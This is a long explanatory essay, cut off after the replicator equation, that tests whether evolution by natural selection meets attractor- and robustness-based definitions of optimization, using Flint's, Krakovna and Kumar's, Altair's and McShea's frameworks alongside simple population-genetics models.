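# Does evolution by natural selection count as optimization under attractor and robustness definitions?

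## What an optimizing system is, and the biology needed to test evolution

Evolution by natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population over generations. People often describe it as a kind of optimization, for example when they say that selection improves a wing or arrives at a good design for an eye. Here, an optimizing system is one that tends to move from a broad set of states to a smaller target set, and still does so when disturbed. Whether an evolving population is such a system depends partly on evidence from laboratories, living species and fossils, and partly on which states we count as its target.

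According to *Defining optimization*, a page on the research group Dovetail's wiki, optimization has no accepted formal definition, and people tend to feel they know it when they see it. But most proposed definitions share a core idea, which Alex Flint's June 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization* states most clearly.

### Flint's definition and the cases it sorts

Flint defines an optimizing system in terms of a configuration space, the set of all states the system can be in for the purpose of the analysis. The basin of attraction is the set of starting states in that space from which the system reaches a target set, which must be smaller than the basin. The system is an optimizing system if it tends to move to the target set from anywhere in the basin and keeps moving toward the same target set after a perturbation. "System" means the whole physical arrangement, including both whatever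 does the work and whatever it works on. Flint does not require a mind or a separate part that does the optimizing.

One of his examples is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. It minimizes y = (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The program starts from a guess, calculates the slope of y there, takes a small step downhill and repeats. With a step size of 0.01, a guess of 1 becomes 1.04, then about 1.08, and approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, the next step starts from the new number, and the program still gets to 1.414. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer if someone changed its data like this.

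Flint says the basin includes every number the computer can represent, but it is somewhat smaller. With the same step size, a guess of −1 ends at −1.414, a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, and a guess of 10 overshoots by more each time and diverges. The program is still an optimizing system for the target 1.414, but the edges of its basin have to be calculated.

A ball in a valley also qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint's living example is a tree, alone in a sealed region a hundred metres on each side, with fertile soil and air. The configuration space is every arrangement of the atoms in that region, almost all of which are a featureless gas. The basin is every arrangement that contains a viable tree, even one that is still a seed in the ground, and the target set is every arrangement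 in which the tree has reached its full size. If someone saws off a branch, the tree will have a different final shape but will still reach full size. So a system can still count as optimizing when a disturbance changes which member of the target set it reaches.

According to Flint, billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one while they are moving changes where they come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back to the old one. Daniel Filan raised the bottle cap as an objection to definitions that would count anything that confines matter to a small region as an optimizer. A cap keeps water in the bottle, but the water ends up inside only if it is inside already. The basin is therefore no larger than the target set, and a molecule outside has no tendency to return. The same objection can be made to counting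 a lineage that merely goes on existing.

Whether something is an optimizing system depends on the target. Flint's verdicts on the billiard table and the satellite hold for the targets he has in mind, but not for every target. Friction brings the balls to rest from any start and after any nudge, and the motionless states are a tiny share of all the positions and velocities the balls could have. The table is therefore an optimizing system for the target "all balls at rest", though not for any particular arrangement of balls. Drag from the thin upper air eventually brings down a satellite in low orbit, so the satellite is an optimizing system for the target "debris on the Earth". In the same way, a population may be an optimizing system for one target and not for another.

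The size of the target set also matters. The universe as a whole drifts toward maximum disorder. Flint points out that disordered states already fill almost the entire configuration space, so if they are taken as the target set, the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

Flint also contrasts his definition with an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky looks for end states that rank high in some agent's preferences and would hardly ever arise by chance. Flint mainly asks whether the system keeps heading for its target after a disturbance. The difference is large for evolution. An eye is a very improbable arrangement of matter, but that doesn't establish whether populations evolve eyes from many starting points or regain them after a disturbance.

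### Degrees of optimization, and their limits in time

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and offers three measures of it, including robustness and duality. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance, and how large a disturbance, the system can absorb while still moving toward its target. A ball with a robot to move it is more robust than a ball alone because the robot can lift it over a barrier, although the robot also adds a weakness, since one flipped bit in its memory may disable it. Duality is how far the system can be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The robot and ball are easy to divide this way, but a tree is not, because its DNA is in every cell and the whole plant gathers light and water.

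A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would turn it into an equally good optimizer with a different target. Changing a few bits will do this for the robot, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a new resting place. The tree is somewhere in between, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

Robustness bears most directly on evolution, but retargetability makes it harder to judge whether evolution is robust. A trace of antibiotic in a flask of bacteria can change which variants prosper. Under the definition, this could count either as a failure to hold the old target or as retargetability to a new one.

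None of these systems lasts forever, because in a sealed chamber the power eventually runs out and the structures decay until only a uniform gas remains. Flint suggests either assuming that power comes from outside or claiming only that the system tends toward its target up to some time T. Every basin of attraction also has a boundary, and Flint says that a system pushed past it "dies". On this view, an existential catastrophe is the moment when "the optimizing system of life on Earth" crosses that boundary.

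With that phrase, Flint assumes that life on Earth is an optimizing system without specifying its target set or basin. The essay comes closest to discussing natural selection in the tree example, where Flint considers whether selection drives the tree's growth and sets the idea aside. Selection may explain how the tree came to exist, but it does not drive the growth of this particular seed into a full-sized tree. Flint never tests an evolving population against the definition.

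### The definition in symbols

Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, gave Flint's idea a mathematical form. Conway's Game of Life is a toy universe, an unlimited grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines, from a cell and its eight neighbours, whether that cell will be alive at the next step. A pattern is an assignment of "alive" or "dead" to every cell on the grid. The object under study is a pattern p with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings are another pattern, the context c. The expression c(p), an "instantiation" of p, stands for the board that results from setting p down in c, where p replaces whatever c had in the cells it covers and in a border one cell wide. A property P is a set of boards and plays the part of the target set. If stepⁿ means n applications of the rule, the definition runs:

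*p is robust for P within C if, for every context c in the set C, there is some n such that stepⁿ(c(p)) is in P.*

The basin of attraction of p for P is the largest set of contexts for which this holds.

An "eater" corresponds to the ball in the valley. It is a small pattern that can absorb gliders, which are small groups of cells that travel diagonally across the grid. Let P contain only the board with the eater and nothing else. A board with an eater and a glider on the right course soon becomes the board with the eater alone, so that context belongs to the basin. The glider corresponds to the satellite, since a collision can redirect it and it does not recover its path. A "block" of four live cells, which does not change on its own, corresponds to the bottle cap.

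Read strictly, the condition requires only that the board enter P at some step, and the board may leave afterwards. Krakovna and Kumar call this achieving P, and they call it fixing P when the board is in P at every step beyond some point. The two are equivalent if a board that enters P never leaves. But mutation continues after a population has arrived at a good set of genes, and it may carry the population away again.

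The formal version also shows how a careless choice of target makes the test useless. Suppose P is the set of all boards produced by placing p in some context. Then p achieves P at step zero in every context, and the basin includes everything. Krakovna and Kumar ran into a subtler version of this problem. They first counted the empty board as an optimizing system because small groups of stray cells die out on it, but withdrew the example when they realized that every finite pattern would qualify for the same reason.

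The configuration space can be abused in a similar way. Adding a thousand idle variables that the rule resets to zero at every step enlarges the basin without changing the size of the target set.

The natural safeguard is to require a large C and a small P, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of either. One could count boards, count live cells, or use the length of the set's shortest description. These measures can disagree badly in biology. For example, "able to fly" is a short description, but the DNA sequences that would satisfy it are too numerous to count.

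They also reverse the definition by holding the contexts fixed and looking for the smallest property that the pattern still reaches from all of them. This is probably the best way to frame the question about evolution, because every population tends toward something, even if it is only the set of all possible populations. The question is then how narrow a target the population reliably reaches.

### Disturbances, changed rules and chance

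The online notebook *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* (2025) describes a dynamical system as a space of states and a rule that takes each state to another. One can therefore perturb either the state or the rule. A state perturbation moves the system to another state but leaves the rule unchanged, as when someone pushes the ball or a storm kills nine-tenths of a population at random. A rule perturbation alters how the system changes from then on, as when someone tilts the valley or the climate turns permanently colder. Internal noise is chance within the rule itself, so the same state may lead to different next states without any outside interference.

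The configuration space determines what counts as state and what counts as rule. Flint requires systems to be described physically, down to their atoms, so only the laws of nature count as the rule. Turning the ball into a cube, a disturbance that Flint says the valley system does not survive, therefore changes the state. It would change the rule if the configuration space contained only the ball's position and velocity. Similarly, an ice age is a rule perturbation for a biologist who tracks the genes of a mouse population, but a state perturbation for one who tracks mice, air and ice together.

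In an assessment of Flint's essay for the *2020 Review* of the online forum LessWrong, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the clause about perturbations is redundant. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, a system that is disturbed but stays in the basin will still reach the target set. Without that clause, the definition describes an ordinary attractor, a set of states toward which a system tends from a wide variety of starting conditions. Flint had already called optimizing systems and attractors very close ideas.

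Kosoy is right about state perturbations in a deterministic system, where the only open question is how wide the basin is. The argument does not cover rule perturbations, because the new rule may have a different basin for that target, or none. Nor does it cover internal noise, which can move a system out of the basin without any push from outside. Populations live in changing environments and are subject to chance in every generation, so the clause about perturbations adds a requirement for them.

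In 2023, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen defined goal-directedness in terms of attractors. According to the summary in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a system is goal-directed to the extent that perturbations do not push it out of its basin of attraction. Heylighen derives several older criteria from this, including equifinality (reaching the same end from different beginnings). He also derives two criteria that the biologist Daniel McShea uses, persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (finding that path from many starting points). Heylighen does not count a ball in a bowl as goal-directed, and he requires a system to be far from thermodynamic equilibrium, as living populations are. Dovetail, in *Defining optimization*, accepts that attractors represent optimizers, even if some are uninteresting. If that is right, answering "yes" for evolution would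 only put it in the same category as a ball rolling in a bowl, and the more interesting questions would be how wide its basin is and how narrow its target is.

### Selection, landscapes and chance in biology

In 1970, Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* takes as a starting point. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments. Parents pass on some of this difference in success to their offspring. In Darwin's example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so fewer of them starve, and their pups inherit the long legs.

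Some authors use "natural selection" for the whole cycle and others for the sorting step alone. The candidate optimizing system is a population going through the whole cycle, including mutation and chance.

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. Because it is an expectation, a fit wolf that lightning kills before it breeds was still fit. A genotype is an organism's genetic makeup, which can be pictured as a string of DNA letters that mutation alters. A fitness landscape maps each genotype to its fitness, with genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. DNA has four letters, so a stretch of ten letters has 1,048,576 possible versions, each with thirty neighbours if only single-letter substitutions count. A gene of a thousand letters has about 10⁶⁰² possible versions.

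A genotype fitter than all its neighbours is a fitness peak. Selection tends to move a population uphill, so each peak is a possible end point, as the bottom of a valley is for the ball. Unlike the ball, a population usually occupies many positions at once, because its members have different genotypes, and its state is the list of those genotypes' frequencies. Each landscape applies to one environment, so a lasting change of environment reshapes the landscape and is a rule perturbation.

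Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of gene variants that occurs because populations are finite. In a population of twenty mice, an owl may by chance eat the only carrier of a useful mutation before it breeds. Drift is internal noise, and it is weaker in larger populations.

Contingency is the dependence of an evolutionary outcome on chance events or on details of earlier history. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, such as the wings of birds and bats. Contingency doesn't always count against a wide basin. Bird and bat wings differ in their bones, much as two full-grown trees differ in their branches, but both animals still belong to a target set of flying animals. Convergence can suggest a wide basin, but we can't tell from the few lineages that evolved flight how many others began in similar circumstances and stayed on the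 ground.

### What a test has to fix

Anyone who wants to test evolution against these definitions has to settle five things, preferably before looking at the results.

1. The configuration space. A state might be a genotype, a list of gene frequencies, a body form, or an ecosystem together with its climate. It makes a difference whether the space includes extinction, because leaving it out removes the plainest way for a population to fail.

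2. The target set, with a boundary and some measure of its size. Where there is no natural stopping point, one can follow Dovetail's *Optimization*, which defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. With fitness, one can also pick a level and count every population above it as having arrived.

3. The starting states. A dozen flasks of bacteria that all descend from one cell are a dozen runs from a single starting state. They are informative about noise, and much less so about the width of the basin.

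4. The perturbations, by kind and by size. Recovery after a random cull is evidence about state perturbations only, and it leaves open what the same population would do in a permanently warmer sea.

5. The time horizon, and whether the system must stay in the target set or only reach it. Generations are often a better unit than years, since bacteria can get through more of them in a day than elephants do in a century. A population that reaches a peak within a thousand generations and has wandered off it by the ten-thousandth passes a test that stops early and requires only arrival. It fails one that requires it to be there at the end.

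## Choosing a target set for evolution: proposals and objections

Flint left open which states evolution heads for. A commenter on the essay posted a proposal from a discussion with a colleague at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They take the configuration space to be every arrangement of matter on a planet, living or not. The basin of attraction is every arrangement that includes living things, and the target set is every arrangement in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly constant.

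The argument in the Johns Hopkins remarks is mostly about predators and prey, which evolve together, so neither gets far ahead. If a predator becomes so good at hunting that it eats all its prey, it dies out too, and the remaining species are in balance. The remarks suggest that the same is true of changes in climate, and conclude that natural selection meets Flint's definition.

Living things can be in balance in many ways, just as a bumpy surface has many valleys. On this account, it is therefore "not right" to say that natural selection optimized for intelligence. Life on Earth rolled into a valley where intelligence arose, and it may not have reached the bottom yet. Humans may turn out to be a predator that ruins itself, and the balance that follows may include only less intelligent animals. "Optimize" here also does not imply that the end state is better than the beginning.

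The point about intelligence is good, but the claim that evolution qualifies is weaker. Nobody can tell from a snapshot of a planet's atoms whether its populations are stable, so the target has to be something like "states from which little changes". Many systems end up in such states, including a billiard table. The balancing also doesn't need natural selection. If all wolves were genetically identical, and all deer too, wolves that ate every deer would still starve, and the other species would still settle down without wolves or deer. Selection makes wolves and deer keep pace with each other, which is a reason to expect continuing change rather than rest.

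Igamberdiev (2023), in *Overcoming the limits of natural computation in biological evolution*, also gives evolution a final state of perfection in self-maintenance and adaptability. This is a much stronger claim, and checking whether populations approach that state would require a measure of perfection.

### McShea's field theory

In 2023 the biologist Daniel McShea argued that most large-scale evolutionary trends would count as goal directed, but he didn't name an end state for any of them. His argument starts from persistence and plasticity, two properties he takes from Gerd Sommerhoff's work of 1950 and Ernest Nagel's of the 1970s. A homing torpedo shows persistence by correcting its course when something pushes it aside, and plasticity by being able to find its target ship from many launching points.

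Nagel saw that a ball in a bowl also has both properties, but he did not want to count it as goal-directed. He therefore required the behaviour to come from an independent mechanism, such as an engine's speed governor, and not simply from a law of nature. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this requirement, which Nagel called "orthogonality", somewhat obscure. McShea objects that a governor obeys the laws of nature too, so there is no principled line to draw.

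*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) requires a system to be far from equilibrium, which also rules out the ball. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* questions this requirement because it excludes Lenia, a simulated world that has no obvious energy variable but satisfies many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. The disagreement matters little for evolution, since populations meet the requirement. But a candle flame meets it too, and meeting it doesn't establish how wide a population's basin is.

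McShea accepts that the ball is goal directed to a small degree. On this theory, persistence and plasticity nearly always come from a field, a physical structure that surrounds the thing it guides and changes more slowly than it. The torpedo moves within the sound field of the ship, and a bacterium swims up a chemical gradient toward food. A lineage changes within its ecology, which includes its predators, food and climate. Wherever random variation takes the lineage, the same ecology favours some variants over others. McShea's main example is the rail of Aldabra, a bird that lost flight there twice.

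In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea defend the idea because mechanisms alone don't explain goal-directed systems. But McShea's own account of what counts as goal-directed is more useful for judging evolution because it is more inclusive. A trend toward larger bodies in birds counts if selection favours size throughout. It also counts if birds started out near the smallest workable size, so that later species could change in size only by getting larger, provided that the lower limit is physical. A trend doesn't count if the limit is purely mathematical, as when the number of limbs can't fall below zero, or if the trend arises by chance.

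Even a bias in mutation can count as goal directed. In the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations replace other RNA letters with U more often than chance would, so the share of U's rises until the damage to the virus becomes too great. McShea calls this goal directed because the virus would approach the same balance from a lower share of U's, and would return to it if displaced. Selection only limits the rise, so goal directedness in this sense isn't unique to natural selection.

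McShea cautions that biologists have documented only a few of the proposed large-scale trends, among them increases in body size and in the number of levels of organization, from single cells to bodies to colonies. In his view, goal-directedness comes in degrees, and no outcome is inevitable, since a lineage may make no progress at all. A trend toward intelligence also would not determine whether the result resembled an octopus or a human.

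Evolution can satisfy field theory without satisfying Flint's definition. Unlike Flint's definition, field theory needs no target set, so a lineage can persist in getting larger without ever reaching an end state. Field theory also requires the field to outlast the change it guides. If the climate shifts permanently, the lineage has a new field, and the theory doesn't require it to return to its old course. Persistence in this sense covers state perturbations and internal noise, but not rule perturbations.

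McShea grants that the theory restates natural selection, and says its purpose is to show how selection resembles other directed processes. The resemblance seems real, but the width of the basin and the size of the target still have to be measured.

### The case that evolution has no goal

Okasha holds that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that the evolutionary process is "in any sense goal-directed". The products of evolution can still have goals, as a salmon does when it swims back to the stream where it hatched. Rosenberg (2012) goes further and denies that there are any purposes or purposive processes in nature. On Rosenberg's view, natural selection builds systems that look purposive to us, but nature contains only linked chains of causes.

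Okasha's objections to defining goals by behaviour bear directly on McShea's and Heylighen's accounts. Such definitions have trouble excluding the marble in the bowl and handling goals that no longer exist, since the salmon may be heading for a stream that has dried up. Most seriously, they can't single out one goal, because the same behaviour is consistent with many.

Okasha illustrates a related point with plankton that move up and down in the water each day. They respond mainly to light, so they can seem to be keeping the light around them constant. But selection probably favoured the behaviour for a benefit that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

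Okasha suspects that people project goals onto processes that merely remind them of someone pursuing an aim. If goal-directed processes do form a real category, Okasha's best candidate for their shared feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps bring it about. Evolution has no such state. For example, a wolf population contains no representation of a faster wolf that guides its mutations.

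Much of this disagreement is about the word "goal". Flint counts the ball in the valley as an optimizing system and does not require anything to represent the target, so a population could have an attractor in Flint's sense but no goal in Okasha's. The problem of many goals is harder to resolve. As wolves evolve longer legs, we can describe them as heading for long legs, speed, full stomachs or more pups. We can't distinguish these descriptions by observation while all four increase together.

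A rule perturbation can test whether the target is long legs or surviving pups. An experimenter could move the wolves to dense forest, where long legs are a hindrance. If their descendants' legs get shorter while the number of surviving pups recovers, "long legs" was the wrong description of the target. The experimenter would separate light from safety for the plankton in the same way, by changing one without the other.

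### Altair's ordering

Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) replaces the target set with an ordering of all the states. The ordering must cover every pair of states, with ties allowed, and be consistent, so that if B ranks above A and C above B, then C ranks above A. Optimization happens when the system moves up the ordering. Altair gives evolution as an example, alongside numerical optimization and human action, and notes that its target is not "written down somewhere".

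To turn this into a number, one also needs a probability for each state, which represents what one would expect without the optimization. The score of a state x, in bits, is

*−log₂ (the total probability of all states that rank at least as high as x).*

Suppose the outcomes of tossing three fair coins are ranked by the number of heads. Three heads has probability 1/8, so it scores 3 bits. Half of the outcomes have at least two heads, so two heads scores 1 bit. One head scores about 0.19 bits, and no heads scores zero. The optimization between two times is the later score minus the earlier one, so it is negative when the system moves to a lower-ranked outcome.

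The same arithmetic applies to a stretch of ten DNA letters, which has 2²⁰ possible versions. If all versions are equally likely and no two are equally fit, the fittest scores 20 bits. A population that moves from the middle of the ranking (1 bit) to the edge of the top 1,024 versions (10 bits) gains 9 bits.

These numbers depend on the probabilities we assign to each version. Suppose that only one version in 1,024 makes a working protein, and we give the others a probability of zero because no living organism could carry them. The fittest version now scores 10 bits, although nothing about the population has changed. Altair accepts that there isn't always an objective way to choose the probabilities, since the score depends on what one wants to measure against.

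The score also omits robustness, which Flint cares about most and Altair treats as a separate measurement. A population that climbs 9 bits once, through a lucky mutation, scores the same as one that would climb 9 bits from almost any start and after almost any setback. When a commenter suggested that a solar flare would qualify as an optimization process, Altair agreed that it probably would, since the concept is meant to be broad enough to include balls that roll into basins. Evolution's place on Altair's list is therefore a weak result on its own.

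### Four candidate targets

These proposals leave four kinds of target worth testing. We can test them on imaginary populations of mice that live on dark rock, where owls catch the pale mice first.

A genotype target is a particular DNA sequence or a particular species. The view that evolution optimizes toward such a target would gain support if populations with different sequences ended up with the same one, and regained it after someone altered a few letters. It would lose support if populations evolved dark fur through different genes, or through different changes to the same gene. Because this is the narrowest target, reaching it would be impressive, but failing to reach it would reveal little about the broader targets.

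A trait target is defined by a trait, such as dark fur, whatever genes produce it. Evidence for this target would be many separate populations that start out different, turn dark on dark rock, and turn dark again after an influx of pale mice. Populations that stay pale on the same rock count against it, and we have to look for them as hard as for the dark ones. The wording also matters, because "dark fur" no longer works as the target if the mice move to pale sand. "Fur that matches the ground" may still work there, but it is a larger target.

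A fitness target is the set of populations at or near a fitness peak, or above a stated fitness. A mouse population can reach it whether the mice survive by being dark, by hiding or by coming out only when owls sleep. If an experimenter loads the mice with harmful mutations and their descendants regain the lost fitness by any route, that counts in favour of calling evolution optimization. Populations that get stuck far below the target, or drift down and stay there, count against it. Experimenters have to measure fitness independently, for instance by having two types compete in fresh trials. If "fitter" only means "whatever spread", populations move toward fitness by definition, and no result could count against the claim.

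Whether the target is a peak or a stated fitness also matters. If a landscape has millions of peaks, most of them low, reaching one is an undemanding target.

Fitness targets have an advantage when the environment changes. Suppose the rock that a population of mice lives on weathers from dark to pale. Dark-furred populations are no longer the fit ones, so if targets are defined by fur color, a population that turns pale has moved from one target to another. But if a state includes the ground as well as the mice, the single target "mice near a fitness peak for the ground they live on" stays fixed, and the population returns to it if it evolves quickly enough.

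A survival target consists of all states in which the mice, or living things of some kind, still exist. Three objections that apply more widely are discussed first, followed by a problem specific to this target.

### Targets chosen after the fact

Altair concedes that one can declare whatever path a system followed to be the ordering and conclude that the system is a strong optimizer. This objection applies especially to evolution, because people usually pick its targets from things that have already evolved.

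*Draft: Detecting optimization*, Altair's companion essay, answers with an analogy. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million tries, but any other sequence of twenty flips is just as rare. Twenty heads is suspicious because it has a simple rival explanation, that the coin always lands heads. If we initially give that explanation a one in 10,000 chance, then after twenty heads it is about a hundred times more likely than a fair coin. A coin rigged to produce one particular jumble of heads and tails would explain that jumble just as well. But there are about a million possible jumbles, so if we split the same one in 10,000 chance among them, a fair coin is still 10,000 times more likely than a coin rigged to produce the jumble we saw.

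Altair generally favours targets with short descriptions, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce them. This rule is good at excluding absurd targets. For example, the exact DNA of every mouse alive today needs a very long description, so the fact that evolution produced it is no evidence that evolution was heading there.

The rule is less helpful for choosing between "has wings", "has feathers" and "can cross water". No general procedure finds the shortest program, so in practice people judge simplicity by the words they have. English has a word for wings because people are interested in flying, but no word for many patterns of bristles on a beetle's leg, which might evolve just as reliably.

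Altair also suggests checking whether the process still moves toward the same target in other environments, and this is probably the better safeguard for evolution. A biologist who has noticed dark mice on one lava flow can propose "dark fur on dark rock" as the target and then test it on other lava flows, where the mice may turn out not to be dark.

### Padding the configuration space

Idle variables that reset to zero can make any basin look enormous, and biology has a realistic example. Among 1,000 newborn mice, any of which may carry a mutation that kills its bearer before it can breed, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of carriers, or about 10³⁰¹. Apart from new mutations, every pattern that leaves enough mice to breed leads to a next generation without carriers. If the target is "dark fur and no carriers", counting the starting states makes the evolution of dark fur look far more impressive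 than it is.

The remedy is to define the target by fur alone, so that it also includes populations of dark mice with carriers. The patterns of carriers then multiply the sizes of the basin and the target by the same factor, which cancels out. The same applies to Altair's score if the ordering ranks states by fur alone. Padding works only when the target includes requirements irrelevant to the question.

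Whether evolution counts as optimization also depends on what we leave out of the space. Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. Such behaviour requires many starting states to lead to few final ones, so disorder must fall in the part of the system one observes. For example, many different populations of mice converge if we track only the frequency of genes for dark fur, but traces of their differences remain if we track every atom, including the remains of the pale mice that owls ate.

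A claim about evolution's basin must list the variables it concerns, and nobody should compare the basins of two systems unless their lists are comparable. Convergence can still be real under these conditions.

### Goals with no upper bound

A target set suits a reachable goal, but fitness may have no maximum. For example, bacteria in one long laboratory experiment have kept gaining fitness. Flint's essay discusses a similar case, in which a person works to make money. There is no highest possible bank balance, but Flint still counts the person and the economy together as an optimizing system.

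Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees Celsius. A goal can also be a gradient or "fitness" function over all states, in which case control becomes continual improvement. A stated level of fitness can serve as the target, so the lack of a maximum is not a serious obstacle. The level has to be above where most of the populations began, because a population that starts at or above it is already in the target set.

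A harder problem is that fitness may not rank types consistently. Among three types of mice, for example, B might displace A, C displace B, and A displace C. Selection drives each replacement, and the population cycles through the three types. Altair's ordering does not exist in this case if we rank types by which displaces which. An experimenter can get a consistent ranking by comparing every type with a single standard, such as a preserved sample of the ancestor, but success against the ancestor may differ from success against current rivals.

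### Survival and the bottle cap

A clear advantage of survival as a target is that no outside observer has to choose it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes goal-directedness in living systems as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to keep, recover or create the conditions it needs to continue. A machine's goal, by contrast, usually comes from outside. Using survival as the target would therefore answer the objection about targets chosen after the fact, at least for an organism. It is less clear whether a lineage is this kind of organization, since mice do not maintain their species the way a mouse's organs maintain the mouse.

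But survival fails as a target set in the same way as the bottle cap. If the target is every state in which a species exists, no state outside the target leads into it, because an extinct species does not evolve again. The basin therefore can't be larger than the target.

The comparison makes survival look like a better target set than it is. The Johns Hopkins colleague imagined a cap that lets water into the bottle but not out. That bottle would gradually collect all the water in a sealed room and would be an optimizing system. A species, by contrast, can leave the set of surviving states but can't get back in. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* defines an attractor as a region that a system can enter but not leave, and that contains no smaller such region. Extinction fits the first part of this definition, while survival is the reverse.

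The survival of a species still fails as a target set when the definition allows for chance. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) states that systems exposed to random events generally have no strict attractors, because something can always push them out. One can instead measure how attractive a region is by the probability that the system enters it minus the probability that it leaves. For the survival of a species, the probability of entering is zero and the probability of leaving is positive, so the difference is negative. For a species that lasts ten million years, the difference in any one year is close to zero but still negative.

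One can repair the target by narrowing it to "at least 10,000 mice". If any population of more than 100 grows back to that size, the basin is larger than the target, and a storm that kills nine-tenths of the mice is a disturbance from which they recover. This target satisfies the definition, but natural selection doesn't cause the recovery, since genetically identical mice would recover just as well by breeding until food ran short.

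Selection would matter if the environment changed permanently, say because the mice's food became slightly poisonous, and the mice began to decline and recovered only because a resistant type spread. That would be evidence that evolution keeps populations going through rule perturbations. Counting the species alive today can't provide this evidence, because the count leaves out those that failed to adapt.

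Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that the resulting self-maintaining systems are a model of how life began. If so, some lifeless states lead to living ones, and the basin for "life of some kind exists" may be larger than the target after all. But chemistry would draw those states in before there were any populations for natural selection to act on.

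## Theory without chance: when selection has an attractor

Mathematical models are a good place to start testing whether evolution counts as optimization, because their configuration space and rule are explicit and anyone can work out the basin of attraction. In the simplest models the population is infinitely large, which removes genetic drift and makes it easier to see what selection does by itself.

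### One gene with two variants

Mice have two copies of most genes, one from each parent. Suppose one gene has two variants, A and a, so that each mouse is AA, Aa or aa. Let the fitnesses be 0.8 for AA, 1 for Aa and 0.9 for aa. A fitness of 0.8 could mean that 80% of newborn AA mice survive to breed. The state of the population is p, the share of all copies of the gene that are A, and the configuration space is every value of p from 0 to 1.

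If the mice mate at random, a copy of A shares a body with another A with probability p, and with an a with probability 1 − p. The average fitness of the two variants is therefore

*A: 0.8p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.2p*

*a: 1p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 + 0.1p.*

A's advantage over a is 0.1 − 0.3p, where p is A's share of the population, so A spreads when its share is below 1/3 and declines when it is above. In one generation, a share of 1% grows to about 1.1%, and one of 90% shrinks to about 88%. Every population that starts with both variants approaches p = 1/3. Close to that point, each generation removes about 7% of the remaining distance, so a small disturbance halves in nine or ten generations.

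The mean fitness of the population is 0.9 + 0.2p − 0.3p². This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is about 0.933. A population of only Aa mice would have a mean fitness of 1, but it could not last, because half its offspring would be AA or aa. Selection leads to the mix with the highest mean fitness that random mating allows.

This population is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The target is a single point, and the basin is everything except p = 0 and p = 1, where one variant is missing and nothing in the model can bring it back. The population also passes a rule perturbation if we define the target as the highest mean fitness available rather than a particular mix. If the environment changes so that the fitness of AA mice rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the balance moves to p = 1/2, and the population moves toward this new mix because it now gives the highest mean fitness.

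Now let the fitnesses be AA 1, Aa 0.9 and aa 1. A does better than a only if p is above 1/2, so the more common variant takes over, and there are two basins with a boundary at 1/2. A cull that happens to lower A's share from 55% to 45% permanently changes the outcome from all AA to all aa. The basin for the genotype target "all mice are AA" is only the upper half of the configuration space, while the basin for the fitness target "mean fitness is 1" is everything except the boundary point, because mean fitness is 1 whether all mice are AA or all are aa.

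The two ends need not be equally good. If aa mice have a fitness of 0.95 instead of 1, the boundary moves to 1/3, and any population that starts below it ends up all aa, with a mean fitness of 0.95. AA mice are fitter, but while A is rare, almost every copy of it is in an Aa mouse, the least fit kind. Real landscapes may have many such peaks. *How Close to the Optimum Do We Expect Adaptations to Be?* (CSHL Press) gives the example of an RNA molecule that must fold into a certain shape. Many sequences fold equally well, and which one an organism has depends on its history.

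*A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (Bürger, 2013) describes the remaining pattern for two variants: if the fitness of Aa lies between those of AA and aa, the better variant takes over from any starting share. This can be quick, since an advantage of 5% per generation multiplies the ratio of the better variant to the worse one by about 131 in 100 generations. But if the better variant helps only mice with two copies, and its share is 0.5%, only one mouse in 40,000 benefits. The variant then hardly spreads at first, and a test with a short time horizon would miss its eventual takeover.

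### When mean fitness has to rise

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never falls as a system changes over time. (Some authors reverse the sign.) If the quantity strictly rises whenever the system is moving, the system can't cycle, because the quantity would have to be higher on returning to a state than it was there before. A Lyapunov function also supplies the ordering of states that Altair's definition requires, and this ordering comes from the rule of change rather than from where the system ended up.

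Mean fitness is a Lyapunov function for selection on one gene if mating is random, each genotype has a constant fitness and there is no mutation. As Bürger explains, this holds for any number of variants, and every population then converges to an equilibrium. If some stable equilibrium contains all the variants, every population that starts with all of them converges to it. According to *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017), however, populations do not generally climb the surface of mean fitness by the steepest route.

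The reason is easiest to see for types that simply copy themselves. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, writes fᵢ for the growth rate of type i, pᵢ for its share of the population and f̄ for the mean growth rate. Shares change according to the replicator equation:

*dpᵢ/dt = (fᵢ − f̄) pᵢ.*

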